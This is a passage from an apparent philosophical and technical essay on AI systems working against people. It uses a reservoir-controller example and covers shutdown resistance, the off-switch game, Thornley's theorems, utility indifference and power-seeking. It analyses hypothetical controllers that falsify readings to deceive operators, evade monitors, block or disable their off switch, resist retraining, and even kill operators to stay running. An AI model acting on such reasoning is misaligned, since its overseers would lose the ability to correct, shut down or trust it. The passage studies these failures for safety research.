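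One response is the idea of closeness, which goes back to Philippa Foot. Some results are so close to what a person intends that they don't count as separate from it. In Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him have dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't mean to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Delaney thinks that detonating a nuclear weapon over a town and killing its people are that close, but endorses the idea only with reservations because nobody has turned it into a precise standard.

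Quinn avoids the problem by requiring only that the bomber deliberately involves the civilians. This requirement has its own difficulties. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, Jack wants to ask Mary out without his acquaintance Sam sitting nearby, so he gets Sam to leave by telling him about some music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing along the route and that one of them will kill Sam. On Quinn's account, Jack's agency is direct, because he involves Sam in something for his own purposes and harm results. But Jack gains nothing from Sam's death, and in that respect he is more like Strategic Bomber.

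McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, puts a case in the same category as terror bombing if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that the effect will bring significant harm, or a high probability of it. That may be a good rule for assigning blame, but it is too broad as a test for opposition because it includes agents who would be glad to see the harm avoided.

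Someone defending the controller could use Bennett's objection to argue that the controller needed only a number above 40 in the officer's log, and that it didn't matter whether the officer believed the number. Delaney's reply works here too, since the number keeps the valve open only through what the officer believes. Opposition is in any case less exposed to the objection than killing or deceiving. Even on the strictest reading, the controller needs the officer not to close the valve, and the officer would otherwise close it, so getting what the controller needs is the same thing as defeating the officer.

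The strict reading also limits what counts as opposition. The officer presumably wants the farmers to have their water, but the controller doesn't need to frustrate that wish, and it would carry on just the same if the farms found another source. It opposes what the officer would do about the valve, while the officer's disappointment over the crops is a side effect.

### Is adjustment necessary?

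Fischer and colleagues describe another character, Bill, who wants Sam dead. Bill expects the drunk drivers to kill Sam, but drives to the coffeehouse to run him over in case they don't. Sam notices Bill's flashy car, swerves onto some railroad tracks and dies under a train. By Quinn's definition, Bill's agency is indirect, because what he intended for Sam isn't what killed him. Fischer and colleagues think Bill's agency is direct, partly because he "would adjust his behavior" to carry out his plan.

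The example suggests that a definition should be based on why an agent acts and what it would do in other circumstances, not on how the harm occurs. A controller that sends a false figure opposes the officer even if the officer never reads it.

An agent can oppose someone without being able to adjust to countermeasures. Suppose a controller sends one figure a year, the officer immediately decides whether to leave the valve open, and the controller can't otherwise affect the decision. If it sends a false figure to keep the valve open, it has opposed the officer without any chance to respond to a countermeasure. A crude controller might also have only one way to deceive the officer and keep using it after the officer had installed a second meter.

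A system's adjustment to safeguards is better understood as evidence of its purpose, and often the best evidence available. A system that deletes an archive of its own activity logs may have needed the disk space, or it may have wanted nobody to read the logs, and the deletion looks the same either way. But if the operators keep a copy on another machine, only a system that wanted to hide the logs has a reason to go after the copy too. Adjustment also accounts for much of the danger, because a system that can't change its methods is stopped by the first safeguard it didn't plan for.

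### Four hard cases

A chess program meets all three conditions. Suppose one move wins the opponent's queen unless the opponent finds a reply that wins them the game. Another move wins only a pawn but is safe against every reply. A standard program scores each move by assuming the opponent will make the best reply, so it takes the pawn. The program represents what the opponent could do, chooses moves because they defeat the opponent's plans, and changes course when the opponent does.

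Nobody minds when an AI works against its opponent in a game, because the opponent agreed to play. McMahan (1994) suggests that consent can cancel the usual objection to harming someone intentionally, and that this may explain why games and markets permit it. Opposition is therefore not always wrong, and a company may well want its security software to oppose burglars.

The chess program also shows that a system can oppose a person with very little information about them. It would run the same search against a grandmaster, a child or another copy of itself. It has a set of legal replies and a way of ranking them, but nothing that represents its opponent's beliefs or hopes.

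In business, harming a rival as a side effect can look much like removing it on purpose. Suppose a product costs $8 to make and sells for $12. One firm finds a cheaper process and cuts its price to $10 because many more people will buy at that price. A rival it has barely heard of goes out of business as a side effect. Another firm, still paying $8, cuts its price to $6 and loses $2 on every sale. This makes sense only if its rival closes and the price can then go back up, so the firm is trying to remove an obstacle. If the rival gets a loan and stays open, the second firm has a reason to keep its price low for longer.

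Ordinary competition falls between opposition and indifference. A firm that matches its rival's price is trying to win a sale that the rival also wants. It opposes the rival only over that customer and doesn't need the rival to fail. Businesses accept this as normal, but competition law in many countries restricts pricing meant to drive a rival out of the market.

A virus that evolves to escape human immunity has no model of its hosts and cannot choose what it does. Variants arise at random, and those that antibodies recognize poorly leave more descendants. The population as a whole still adapts remarkably well to whatever the immune system does. In a sense, a variant is common because it defeats immunity, but this happens through natural selection, and no virus acts for that reason.

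If opposition requires a choice, the virus doesn't oppose anyone. Training can work similarly. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor flags its output, training may strengthen habits that the monitor misses, even if the model doesn't know there is a monitor. As with the officer's second meter, something keeps finding the monitor's weak points. Once training stops, those habits stay as they are, and a new monitor of a different kind has a good chance of catching them. But a model that was evading the monitor on purpose could look for the new one's weaknesses.

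Finally, take a recommendation system that earns reward for the time people spend watching videos. In its data, people who see a lot of angry clips in their first week watch more in later months, so it shows new users angry clips, and their tastes change. The system stores viewing histories but has no representation of viewers' tastes or wishes. It uses its viewers, since it would earn no reward without them. But the fact that viewers would object to the clips isn't its reason for showing them, so it isn't opposing the viewers.

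Suppose a viewer decides to stop after 30 minutes each night, and the system learns to start a cliffhanger at minute 29. The cliffhanger gains viewing time by getting her past her own limit. The system may have only a record that she tends to leave at minute 30 and leaves less often in the middle of a story. That record contains little information about her, but it predicts what she would otherwise do, and the system picks the cliffhanger because it keeps her from doing it. This is probably a mild form of opposition.

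Of the three conditions, opposition therefore requires only purpose in full. It also requires representation, but only in a weak form. The system must have some information about the response it defeats, but it needn't know that a person is behind that response.

### What a model of people adds

If opposition required a rich model of people, developers could prevent it by building AI systems without one. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant advise caution about designs for advanced AI that rely on models of human preferences or behavior, and recommend more research on designs that don't. An AI might, for example, do useful engineering while knowing a lot about materials and very little about its users.

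One of their reasons is that an AI's work is harder for people to check when the AI has a model of them. If a system knows nothing about what its users find convincing, their approval of a design is fairly independent evidence that the design is good. If it has learned what they approve of and used that to produce the design, their approval is weaker evidence. In the reservoir example, an officer learns little by checking whether the figures look plausible if the controller chose them for their plausibility.

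Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models would be difficult. Much of what people want from AI involves people, and a system can learn an implicit model of them from data not intended to teach it one. The proposal comes too late for current language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

An AI could arguably work against people without knowing they exist. Suppose the officer replaces the hand-operated valve with an automatic one that closes when a sensor reads 40. A controller that knows only about sensors and valves could learn to spray water on the sensor. That would defeat the officer's purpose in installing the valve, even though the controller has no idea the officer exists. If the controller does this to keep the valve open, it seems reasonable to call it opposition, since an automatic valve carries out a person's decision much as a locked door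 does. But a system without a model of people would be much worse at persuading or blackmailing the officer, or at guessing where the next sensor will go.

A controller that has no information about people can't account for farmers' need for water, so it is more likely to ruin them as a side effect. The information that would let it avoid harming people is largely the same information that would let it deceive them. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal is therefore most attractive for narrow technical work that an AI can do with little effect on people.

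### Where alignment researchers draw the line

Under Paul Christiano's influential 2018 definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives rather than its knowledge, so an assistant who buys apples, wrongly thinking that the operator prefers them to oranges, is still aligned. An AI that plots to kill everyone, and hides the plot because it knows the operator would object, is not aligned.

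Failing to be aligned in this sense is much broader than opposition. The version A controller isn't trying to do what its owners want, and it isn't trying to stop them either. The definition also allows an aligned AI to oppose people. Christiano grants that an AI pursuing someone's long-term values might take power away from that person in the short term, for the sake of speed or safety. He would call it aligned, though not corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He also admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system at all. (The section "Attempts to define optimizing against a person" covers efforts to make such words precise.)

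Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish different ways this can happen, several of which involve no opponent. For example, a measure that tracks a goal well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so at extremes, as counting jobs did once the controller had taken most of the water. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals knows which measure someone relies on and exploits that.

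In version B, the officer relies on the reported level as a measure of the real one, and the controller makes the reported level stop tracking the real one. Adversarial Goodhart is close to opposition as defined here, but it covers only cases in which the victim relies on a measure. An AI that locked the officer out of the valve room would oppose the officer without manipulating a measure.

Under the non-adversarial principle, which Yudkowsky set out on Arbital, designers should build an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If part of the system starts to search for a way to outwit the operators, the design has already failed, even if the designers expect the search to find nothing. He compares building an AI that conflicts with its operators to building a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down. A related test is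 to imagine that the AI suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would then cause a disaster, people are safe now only because its knowledge and power are limited.

The version A controller satisfies the principle as long as nobody can stop it, because it isn't trying to get around anyone. It fails the related test, since with unlimited power it would presumably take all the water in the world. This is a good reason to have both, because the principle alone would permit an indifferent AI that has not yet met resistance.

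Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, counts an AI as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Both bombers know that the children will die, so an AI in either position would count as misaligned if its developer had not wanted those deaths. Knowledge is a more practical test than motive, because investigators can often find out what a system was in a position to know, while finding out why it acted requires experiments or some way to read its reasoning.

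The narrower category of opposition is more useful after an incident, when someone has to decide whether a better meter would have prevented the harm.

### Sorting the cases

Hostility is easy to confuse with the other ways of working against people, because a hostile AI would also use some of them and remove others. The difference, as in the earlier case of free cooling, is that a hostile AI would keep doing the harm even if it gained nothing else by it. The bad behavior of present-day systems mostly seems to fall short of hostility. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so to complete a task or to serve some other goal that people can readily understand. (The section "What experiments and incidents show about motives" examines the evidence.)

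A single plan can involve several of these relations, so it is better to sort its steps one at a time.

| Relation to people | Why the AI takes the step | If those people were absent | In the reservoir example | Is it opposition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side effect | For some other result | It would act the same way | Draining water that the farms need | No |
| Use of people | Their involvement helps it | It would need a substitute | Getting the officer upstream to release more water | Only if it has to defeat what they want or would do |
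| Removal of people as obstacles | They would get in its way | It could skip the step | Sending a false level so that the valve stays open | Yes |
| Hostility | Harm to them is a final goal | It would have nobody to harm | Draining the reservoir so that the crops fail | Yes |

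## Why an indifferent AI may resist being shut down

The controller in version B deceives the water officer because the officer can close a valve. It has a similar reason to oppose anyone who can switch it off, even if staying on is not part of its goal. Many AI safety researchers expect the same of AI systems in general, because staying on is useful for almost any goal.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

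In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to protect itself, improve itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources. In a lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess robot because it sounds harmless. Without careful design, he said, the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own standards.

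He called these tendencies drives, but the argument doesn't involve a survival instinct. Stuart Russell wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that a machine tries to go on existing because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the tendency is innate or people put it there.

Bostrom's 2012 paper turned the idea into a general thesis, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes in full. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

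The second part doesn't follow from the first without further assumptions. A driver's license would help most people with most of their plans, but plenty of people don't have one because getting it would take more time and money than it is worth to them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that the thesis is weaker than its supporters suggest. If an agent's desires were picked at random, they would bias it toward certain choices, such as keeping its options open, but would not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* replies that the case of shutdown doesn't depend on any such bias. If a goal requires an agent to keep running for a while, stopping the agent early leaves the goal less fulfilled, whatever the goal is. That seems right, but it shows only that shutdown would set back the agent's goal. Whether the agent will try to prevent shutdown depends on several other things.

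### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the owners of the data center install a switch that turns off the controller. The controller has 100 jobs to do, and it will complete all of them if the operators leave it on and none if they shut it off. It can block the switch, perhaps by locking the operators out of the control panel, but doing so uses computing time that would have completed 5 jobs.

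If there is a 30 percent chance that the operators will press the switch, complying gives the controller an average of 0.7 × 100 = 70 jobs. Blocking gives it 95, so it blocks the switch.

More generally, if the chance of shutdown is p, the controller can expect to complete 100 × (1 − p) jobs if it complies and 95 if it blocks the switch. Blocking is better whenever p is more than 5 percent. At 2 percent, the same controller would leave the switch alone and expect 98 jobs. It has the same goal and the same lack of concern for the operators in both cases, and it opposes them only when it expects that they are likely enough to interfere.

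The controller has a reason to block the switch only if all five of the argument's premises hold. In each row of the table below, one of them fails.

| Premise | How it could fail | Complying | Blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (All five hold) | | 70 | 95 |
| The goal is unfinished | The controller has already done all 100 jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Shutdown would stop progress toward it | A backup system would do 90 of the jobs | 97 | 95 |
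| People may shut the system down | The chance is only 2 percent | 98 | 95 |
| Prevention is possible and cheap enough | Blocking costs 40 jobs | 70 | 60 |
| Nothing else in the goal weighs against it | The goal subtracts 30 points for obstructing the operators | 70 | 65 |

The first premise holds more often than one might hope. An AI may never be quite certain that it has finished its task, as in Bostrom's example of the million paperclips, so it may have a reason to keep running and check.

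The backup system matters because the controller's goal is to get jobs done, not to keep itself running. It has no reason to resist being replaced by a successor that would do the same work, but it would object to staying on with a different goal. If the operators planned to retrain it to look after the farms, it would expect few jobs to get done afterward, much as if it were shut down.

The third and fourth premises require the system to know about the switch and be able to affect it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, as an example of a system that people can safely turn off whatever it may want, because it doesn't know they can turn it off and can't stop them.

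An attempt to block the switch may also fail. If the controller's method only halves the chance of shutdown, from 30 to 15 percent, blocking is worth 0.85 × 95, or about 81 jobs, which is still more than the 70 from complying. Getting caught is a bigger problem for the controller. If the method always works unless the operators notice and cut the power by hand, they need to catch a little over a quarter of attempts before complying is the better choice. But if the controller already thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they will shut it down, complying is worth only 10 jobs, and they would have to catch about nine attempts in ten. Monitoring is therefore a weak deterrent when the controller knows that the operators have decided to shut it down.

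The last premise involves indifference. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro considers a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the chess robot. The robot acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and a simple chess goal gives no negative weight to murder. The same could happen at the data center. If the operators are likely to try the switch four times, the controller would lose 20 jobs by blocking them all. If it would lose only 12 by getting rid of the operators, it would do that instead. It wouldn't be hostile to them, since it would stop acting against them if they gave up on the switch.

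*Instrumental succession* objects that Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning assumes either a disposition to self-preservation or a fixed final goal with an explicit utility function (a formula that scores every outcome). The objection is partly right, because the argument applies to systems that choose among possible futures by some fairly stable standard, and a system with a collection of habits might not do that. But the standard needn't be an explicit formula. As Thornley points out, it is enough for an agent to act as if it knew about the switch and wanted to achieve something.

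### A robot that wants to help

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a positive reason to let people switch it off. Unlike the controller, their robot aims to benefit a particular human, though it isn't sure what would benefit her.

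The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can go ahead without asking, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human overseeing it and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always knows what is good for her, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would hurt. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot considers it possible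 that the action is good for her and possible that it is bad.

People make mistakes, so suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. The robot's best guess, which is to go ahead, has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so it defers to her if she is wrong less often than that. If it were 99 percent sure the action was good, it would defer only if her error rate were below 1 percent, and if it were completely certain, it would defer only if she never made mistakes.

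A robot shouldn't always let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. The same reasoning becomes worrying if a robot is wrongly confident that it knows better than an adult. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use to them.

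Later work found the same pattern under looser assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do given any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

None of this gives an indifferent agent a reason to defer. The helpful robot waits because it can learn about its own goal from the human's choice. When the operators press the controller's switch, the controller learns that they don't like what it is doing, but its goal doesn't depend on what they like. Even if it is very uncertain about how many jobs its plan will complete, it learns nothing useful from their decision.

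Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the point precisely with a formula for the value of waiting compared with the robot's best alternative. If the robot's beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot).

π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and its slope is how much this probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice carries information. The second is what it would lose if shutdown were a random event.

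The controller measures value in completed jobs. If the operators' decision is unrelated to jobs, the slope is zero and only the loss is left. In the reservoir example, the slope is probably negative, because the plans that complete the most jobs also take the most water, and the operators are most likely to stop those plans. The switch is then a greater threat to the controller than lightning would be.

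The one exception is when the operators press the switch because a pump is about to burn out. The controller has a reason to want those shutdowns, because it would lose jobs if the pump burned out. It would still have a reason to block the switch whenever it could tell that the operators were pressing it for the farmers' sake.

In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in a more complicated setting, even a helpful robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know from another source, and then decide for itself.

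### Thornley's theorem

The calculations so far assume an agent that maximizes an average score. Thornley proves that the problem of agents interfering with their off switch is more general. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

His first theorem covers situations where the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. This choice affects only how likely the button is to be pressed. He states the theorem's six conditions in terms of lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with a probability for each.

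- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, judging an action now by what it predicts it would do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from what follows.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind having more of a chance at one and less at the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
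- It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a correspondingly lower chance of the second.

Thornley shows that an agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers that the button stay unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers that instead. The proof depends mainly on the last condition. A controller that prefers finishing its jobs to being off must also prefer a 100 percent chance of finishing them to a 70 percent chance. It faces that choice when it can block the switch without giving anything up.

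The theorem also covers AIs that try to get themselves shut down, so it isn't about a desire to survive. A controller that lost points whenever a computer overheated might expect to lose more points in a heat wave than it could gain from running its jobs. It would then try to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming the operators, which would also be a problem for anyone who needed it to keep working.

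An agent with no preference about the button would have no reason to interfere with it, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long one, can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two options or count them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and will often have a reason to interfere with the button.

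The first theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering. The third shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give something up to tamper, and that more patient agents will give up more. If the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, then on Thornley's assumptions it would also give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down before it can discover tomorrow's 101.

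Thornley treats each condition as something designers might try to change. The third is the obvious choice, since they could train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts this would be reliable, because an agent can interfere with a button in many ways. It might hide its behavior, offer misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real button. Training against each method might teach it to avoid only those methods, and an aversion that was strong enough in training might give way when the agent had more to gain from tampering. These are good reasons not to rely on such training alone, but they don't show that it usually fails.

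### Changing what the agent prefers

Another approach, called utility indifference, aims to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down. This is different from the indifference toward people that causes the problem. Thornley explains that Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's score so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version of this idea by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), who introduced the shutdown problem.

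In the data center, the correcting term would be a reward of 100 points whenever the operators shut the controller off before it starts. Complying is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100 points, while blocking is still worth 95, so the controller leaves the switch alone.

If the controller receives fewer than about 83 points for being shut down, blocking the switch is again the better choice. If it receives more than 100, it does best by pressing the switch itself. At exactly 100, if tampering loses it no points, it has no preference among blocking the switch, leaving it alone and pressing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report a similar limit in the work by Soares and colleagues, where the robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

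The payment also gives the controller no reason to keep the switch working. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues wanted an agent not only to tolerate shutdown but also to avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. If the wire to the switch corroded and mending it took computing time the controller could have used for one job, the controller would leave it broken. It would also keep draining the reservoir until someone stopped it, because the payment only makes it indifferent to the switch and gives it no concern for the farms.

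Thornley has worked on a different remedy, which makes the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent prefers one history to another only when both are the same length. It would rather do 100 jobs than 90 in a full day, but it has no preference between a full day with 100 jobs and a half day with 50. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way. The agents collected coins efficiently however long a run lasted, and chose more or less at random between longer and shorter runs.

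Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better, and that people will often want an agent to choose them. He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will either go to jail or not, and either way you would be better off having kept the money. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that it can affect how long it runs. Suppose the controller stops at noon unless it sends a routine request to continue, and the owners want it to run all day. If it sends the request half the time, it averages 75 jobs instead of 100. The loss could be much larger if most of the valuable work came in the afternoon. Cullen and colleagues know about this loss, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

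### Would an AI's goals leave people out?

Thorstad thinks the case for expecting such resistance is incomplete. He questions the specific claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will let people shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He makes three objections to the theoretical arguments that bear on the premises here.

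One objection to the last premise of the shutdown argument is that an agent can have many final goals. Even if staying on helps with one goal, another, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting. The objection works against anyone who infers resistance simply from the usefulness of staying on. The premise is true of the controller only because the example makes the controller indifferent.

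Still, a little respect for the operators may not be enough. At a 30 percent chance of shutdown, the controller complies if it counts obstructing them as a loss of more than 25 points. At 90 percent, the loss would have to be more than 85 points. An agent that accepts shutdown in routine cases might therefore resist when it is sure the operators will shut it down, or when it has much more to lose. Thorstad argues that the outcome depends on what an agent's goals are and how much weight it gives each one, which the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't specify.

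He also argues that the thesis doesn't adequately address catastrophes. Human extinction would severely set back many goals, so an agent with one of those goals would have a reason to accept shutdown before it caused extinction. The controller, for instance, needs customers to send it jobs. This is a fair point about extinction, but it applies less to smaller harms, since the controller can ruin every farm around the reservoir without losing a customer.

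Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything, and a request could change those preferences. For example, a dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but once Thorstad tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to obey. A request to shut down could change an agent's preferences because it is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, much as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also see a difference between tampering with a button and doing so after someone has asked it to shut down, in which case it wouldn't meet the condition of not caring whether it has tampered.

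A request has the opposite effect on the indifferent controller, giving it a stronger reason to lock the operators out. The controller learns that they are serious, so its estimate of the chance of shutdown might rise from 30 to 90 percent. The expected value of complying then falls from 70 jobs to 10, while blocking is still worth 95.

Thorstad accepts that an agent with little concern for people's preferences wouldn't mind disobeying them. But he says it isn't enough to show that AI systems won't always do what people want. His dog doesn't always do what he wants either, he writes, "but he will not eat me." He thinks people who worry about shutdown need to argue that AI systems will have little concern for people's preferences.

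He is right that the shutdown argument starts from indifference and can't also be the evidence for it. Thornley's doubts about training are a partial answer, since nobody can yet check how general or how strong a trained concern for people is. But that leaves the question open, and a developer can't settle it by proving more theorems about agents whose goals the developer has simply assumed. (The section "What experiments and incidents show about motives" covers tests on actual models. Thorstad also challenges the theorems on power-seeking in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and the section "Competition over resources, and whether it leads to conflict" discusses those theorems.)

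### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Retraining threatened the controller much as shutdown did, because a controller with a new goal would no longer work on jobs. Omohundro included goal preservation among the drives he described. He said an agent that loves books wouldn't want an arsonist to turn it into one that burns them. He allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that might deliberately acquire a taste for revenge and let others know, so that they would be afraid to harm it.

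Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to do what a goal she had at the time required.

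A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she fails to do something necessary for painting the wall while she still wants to paint it, which looks like an ordinary failure to take the means to one's end. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that making sure you will lack the means you need later is normally irrational, but not when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer wants to paint it.

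The critic seems to have the stronger argument. If Marian cares on the first day what color the wall ends up, it is hard to see why she should ignore a change that would keep the wall unpainted just because the change is in herself. But the answer depends on what it means to have a goal, and an agent may pursue some goals only while it has them.

Whether an agent resists retraining can depend on how it evaluates its future. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the owners will retrain the controller to look after the farms, after which it would do no jobs. If the controller judges every future by its present goal, retraining is as bad as shutdown, and it again compares 70 jobs with 95. If it judges each future by whatever goal it would have then, it may have no objection to retraining. It might even welcome a new goal, especially an easy one. In the online discussion of *A timing problem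 for instrumental convergence*, one commenter pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals, which would make it fairly useless.

Southan says in the same discussion that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. The paper argues only that giving up a goal isn't irrational. An AI that judged the future by its present goal would resist retraining whether or not rationality required it to.

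The argument also doesn't affect an AI's reason to avoid being shut down. It makes an exception only when the means an agent gives up is the goal itself, and staying on is an ordinary means, like having paint. If the argument succeeds, it removes one reason to expect every rational AI to resist retraining. An AI that could give up its goals in this way would be much easier to correct, but Southan says he hasn't thought about how to build one.

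## Competition over resources, and whether it leads to conflict

The controller in version A drains the farms' reservoir without opposing anyone, because nobody can stop it. If the farmers dig a channel that carries some of the water back to their fields, the controller has a reason to block it, much as it had a reason to lock the operators out of the control panel. An AI that wants something people need can therefore come to oppose them even if nobody threatens to switch it off.

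### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that one reason an AI that cared nothing about people would kill them is that living things are fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun holds vastly more energy, but an AI could use both, so an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it took. Such an AI would be using people without opposing them, like the one in Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms.

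An AI could also make Earth unlivable while working on something else. Soares's example is an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors, or takes it apart, and leaves Earth to freeze. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano writes that climate damage from very rapid industrialization is more important and more plausible. Either way, the deaths are a side effect, since the AI would build the same collectors and factories if no one lived on Earth.

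Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor to the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to catch every attempt. An AI that killed people for this reason would be opposing them.

Different precautions would help in each case. If an AI ruined the climate as a side effect, an underground city with its own heat and air might save people, because the AI would have no reason to look for it. An AI worried about rivals would have a reason, especially if the city had computers.

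### Whether most goals favor power

Soares assumes that more matter and energy would help an AI achieve whatever goals it has, which is part of the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects the most reward possible.

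Suppose the controller has enough water to run one project, P, forever. If it takes the farms' water, it can run either of two larger projects, Q or R, forever. Its developers will give it rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three projects, but nobody knows which project will get which reward. Q or R gets the highest reward in four of the six possible assignments, so taking the water is optimal in those four.

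The particular numbers don't matter. If a reward function makes P the best project, swapping the rewards for P and Q makes Q the best, so the controller should take the water. Every reward function that favors leaving the water alone thus has a partner that favors taking it. The reward functions that make R best also favor taking it, so more favor taking the water than leaving it. Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that the same holds for any farsighted agent if the long-run options after one choice include a copy of those after the other, plus at least one more. If P means being switched off, then by the same count most reward functions favor staying on.

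They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to collect reward from there on:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for the present state, V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. The average is over the possible reward functions. If the reward for each project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the controller's power is 1/2 when it can only run P. Its power is 2/3 when it can choose between Q and R, because the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

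An agent can keep its options open without doing damage. Turner and colleagues note that their results imply an optimal agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it right away, because that would leave the agent with fewer options. Their count also includes every way of shuffling the rewards, while real developers try to choose good rewards. Most importantly, the example doesn't include the farmers. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very farsighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say that they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers other agents.

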